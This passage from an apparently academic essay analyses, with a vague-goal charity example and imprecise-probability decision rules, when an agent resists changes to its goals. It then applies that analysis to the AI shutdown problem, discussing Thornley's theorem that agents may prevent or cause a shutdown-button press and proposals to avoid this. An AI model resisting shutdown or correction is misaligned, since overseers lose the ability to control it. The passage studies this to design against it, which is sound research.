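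|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening to u1 | 10 and 0 | 4 and 4 | yielding | resisting |
| Sharpening to u2 | 0 and 10 | 4 and 4 | resisting | yielding |
| Revenue | −2 and −2 | 4 and 4 | resisting | resisting |
| Evenness, worth 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | neither | neither |
| Evenness, worth 6 | 6 and 6 | 4 and 4 | yielding | yielding |

If the donor wants revenue, resisting is better according to both members of the set. If the donor wants evenness and plan C is worth 6, giving in is better according to both, even though evenness is outside the set. So an agent with a vague goal does not resist every replacement.

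When the donor wants a sharpening, the members rank resisting and yielding differently. E-admissibility and maximality permit the trustees to do either. Gamma-maximin requires them to resist, because the lowest value of resisting is 4 and that of yielding is 0. Bewley's status-quo rule favours whichever response counts as doing nothing. If the change goes through unless the trustees hire a lawyer, they may hire one only if both members rank doing so higher, and u1 doesn't.

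A charity with the goal u1 alone would resist more strongly. It would accept a loss on u1 of up to 12 to keep out revenue, 10 to keep out u2, and 4 to keep out evenness when C is worth 6. For the vague charity, resisting revenue is better on both functions only if the loss from resisting is below 7, and resisting a sharpening is never better on both. If the loss is above 5, giving in to either sharpening is better on both functions, because resisting is then worth less than 0 on each.

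These results depend on the coin toss. If the trustees would win the case and then firmly carry out plan A, resisting would be worth 9 on u1 and −1 on u2. The members would then disagree about evenness at 6, because u1 would favour resisting.

### Who chooses the sharpening

The trustees' freedom to choose u2 themselves doesn't make them indifferent to the court imposing it, so the donor can't cite that freedom to show that they have no grounds to object. E-admissibility permits sharpening to u2 because at least one function in the charity's set ranks it first. Indifference would require every function to assign the sharpening the same value as the alternative, but u1 assigns it 0 and the coin toss 5. If the donor added a gift worth 1 on each function, the sharpening would be worth 1 on u1 and 11 on u2, and the two functions would still rank the options differently.

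The value of letting someone else decide depends on how that person will choose. If the donor would toss a fair coin between u1 and u2, the result is worth 5 on each function, the same as if the charity tossed the coin itself. If the donor would choose u1 70% of the time, the result is worth 7 on u1 and 3 on u2, so it is better than the charity's own toss on u1 and worse on u2. The trustees might also want to make the decision themselves for its own sake, but u1 and u2 as we have defined them measure only species and undisturbed land.

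Trustees who are permitted either to fight or to give in can do badly when the donor tries more than once. Suppose they fight the first attempt to impose u1, as u2 favours, and give in to the second, as u1 favours. They end up with 9 on u1 and −1 on u2, worse on both than the 10 and 0 they would have had by giving in at once. This is the same kind of loss as in Elga's pair of bets, and the trustees can avoid it in the same ways, by planning for the whole series or by keeping a record like Williams's.

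### Agents that do not resist shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using gaps in preferences to stop AI systems from resisting shutdown. He wants agents that shut down when somebody presses a button, neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) restates a theorem of Thornley's on why this is hard. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press the button itself. One assumption is that the agent cares about interference with the button only because of what follows from it.

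Thornley's solution is to train agents that have preferences between possible lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. He adds the condition that an agent with no preference between two results won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, someone who likes all the flavours on an ice-cream wheel equally wouldn't bribe the seller to rig it. Such an agent wouldn't give anything up to postpone its shutdown.

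The valley's vague goal does not by itself have this effect. Suppose the donor's attempt to impose u1 has a 90% chance of success if the trustees do nothing, and a 10% chance if they pay 1 on each function to resist. The charity has no overall preference between being sharpened to u1 and staying vague, so under Thornley's condition it should not pay. But paying raises the value on u2 from 0.5 to 3.5 and lowers it on u1 from 9.5 to 4.5, so E-admissibility and maximality permit the trustees to pay. The ice-cream example is less persuasive when the lack of preference comes from two functions that each assign very different values to the possible results.

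The gaps also differ. The charity would prefer one result if the other became bad enough on both functions, as the quarry is. Thornley's agent would have no preference between a short life and a long one, however good or bad either became.

Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce a model's performance, and that understanding why and how much agents resist shutdown would help to assess whether this loss is justified. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) discuss gaps in the preferences of the human whom an AI system assists. If the system makes this person choose between options they can't compare, they may choose differently on different days and seem irrational. For shutdown itself, Benavoli and colleagues give the instruction to shut down strict priority,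 so that no gain on any other task can outweigh it.
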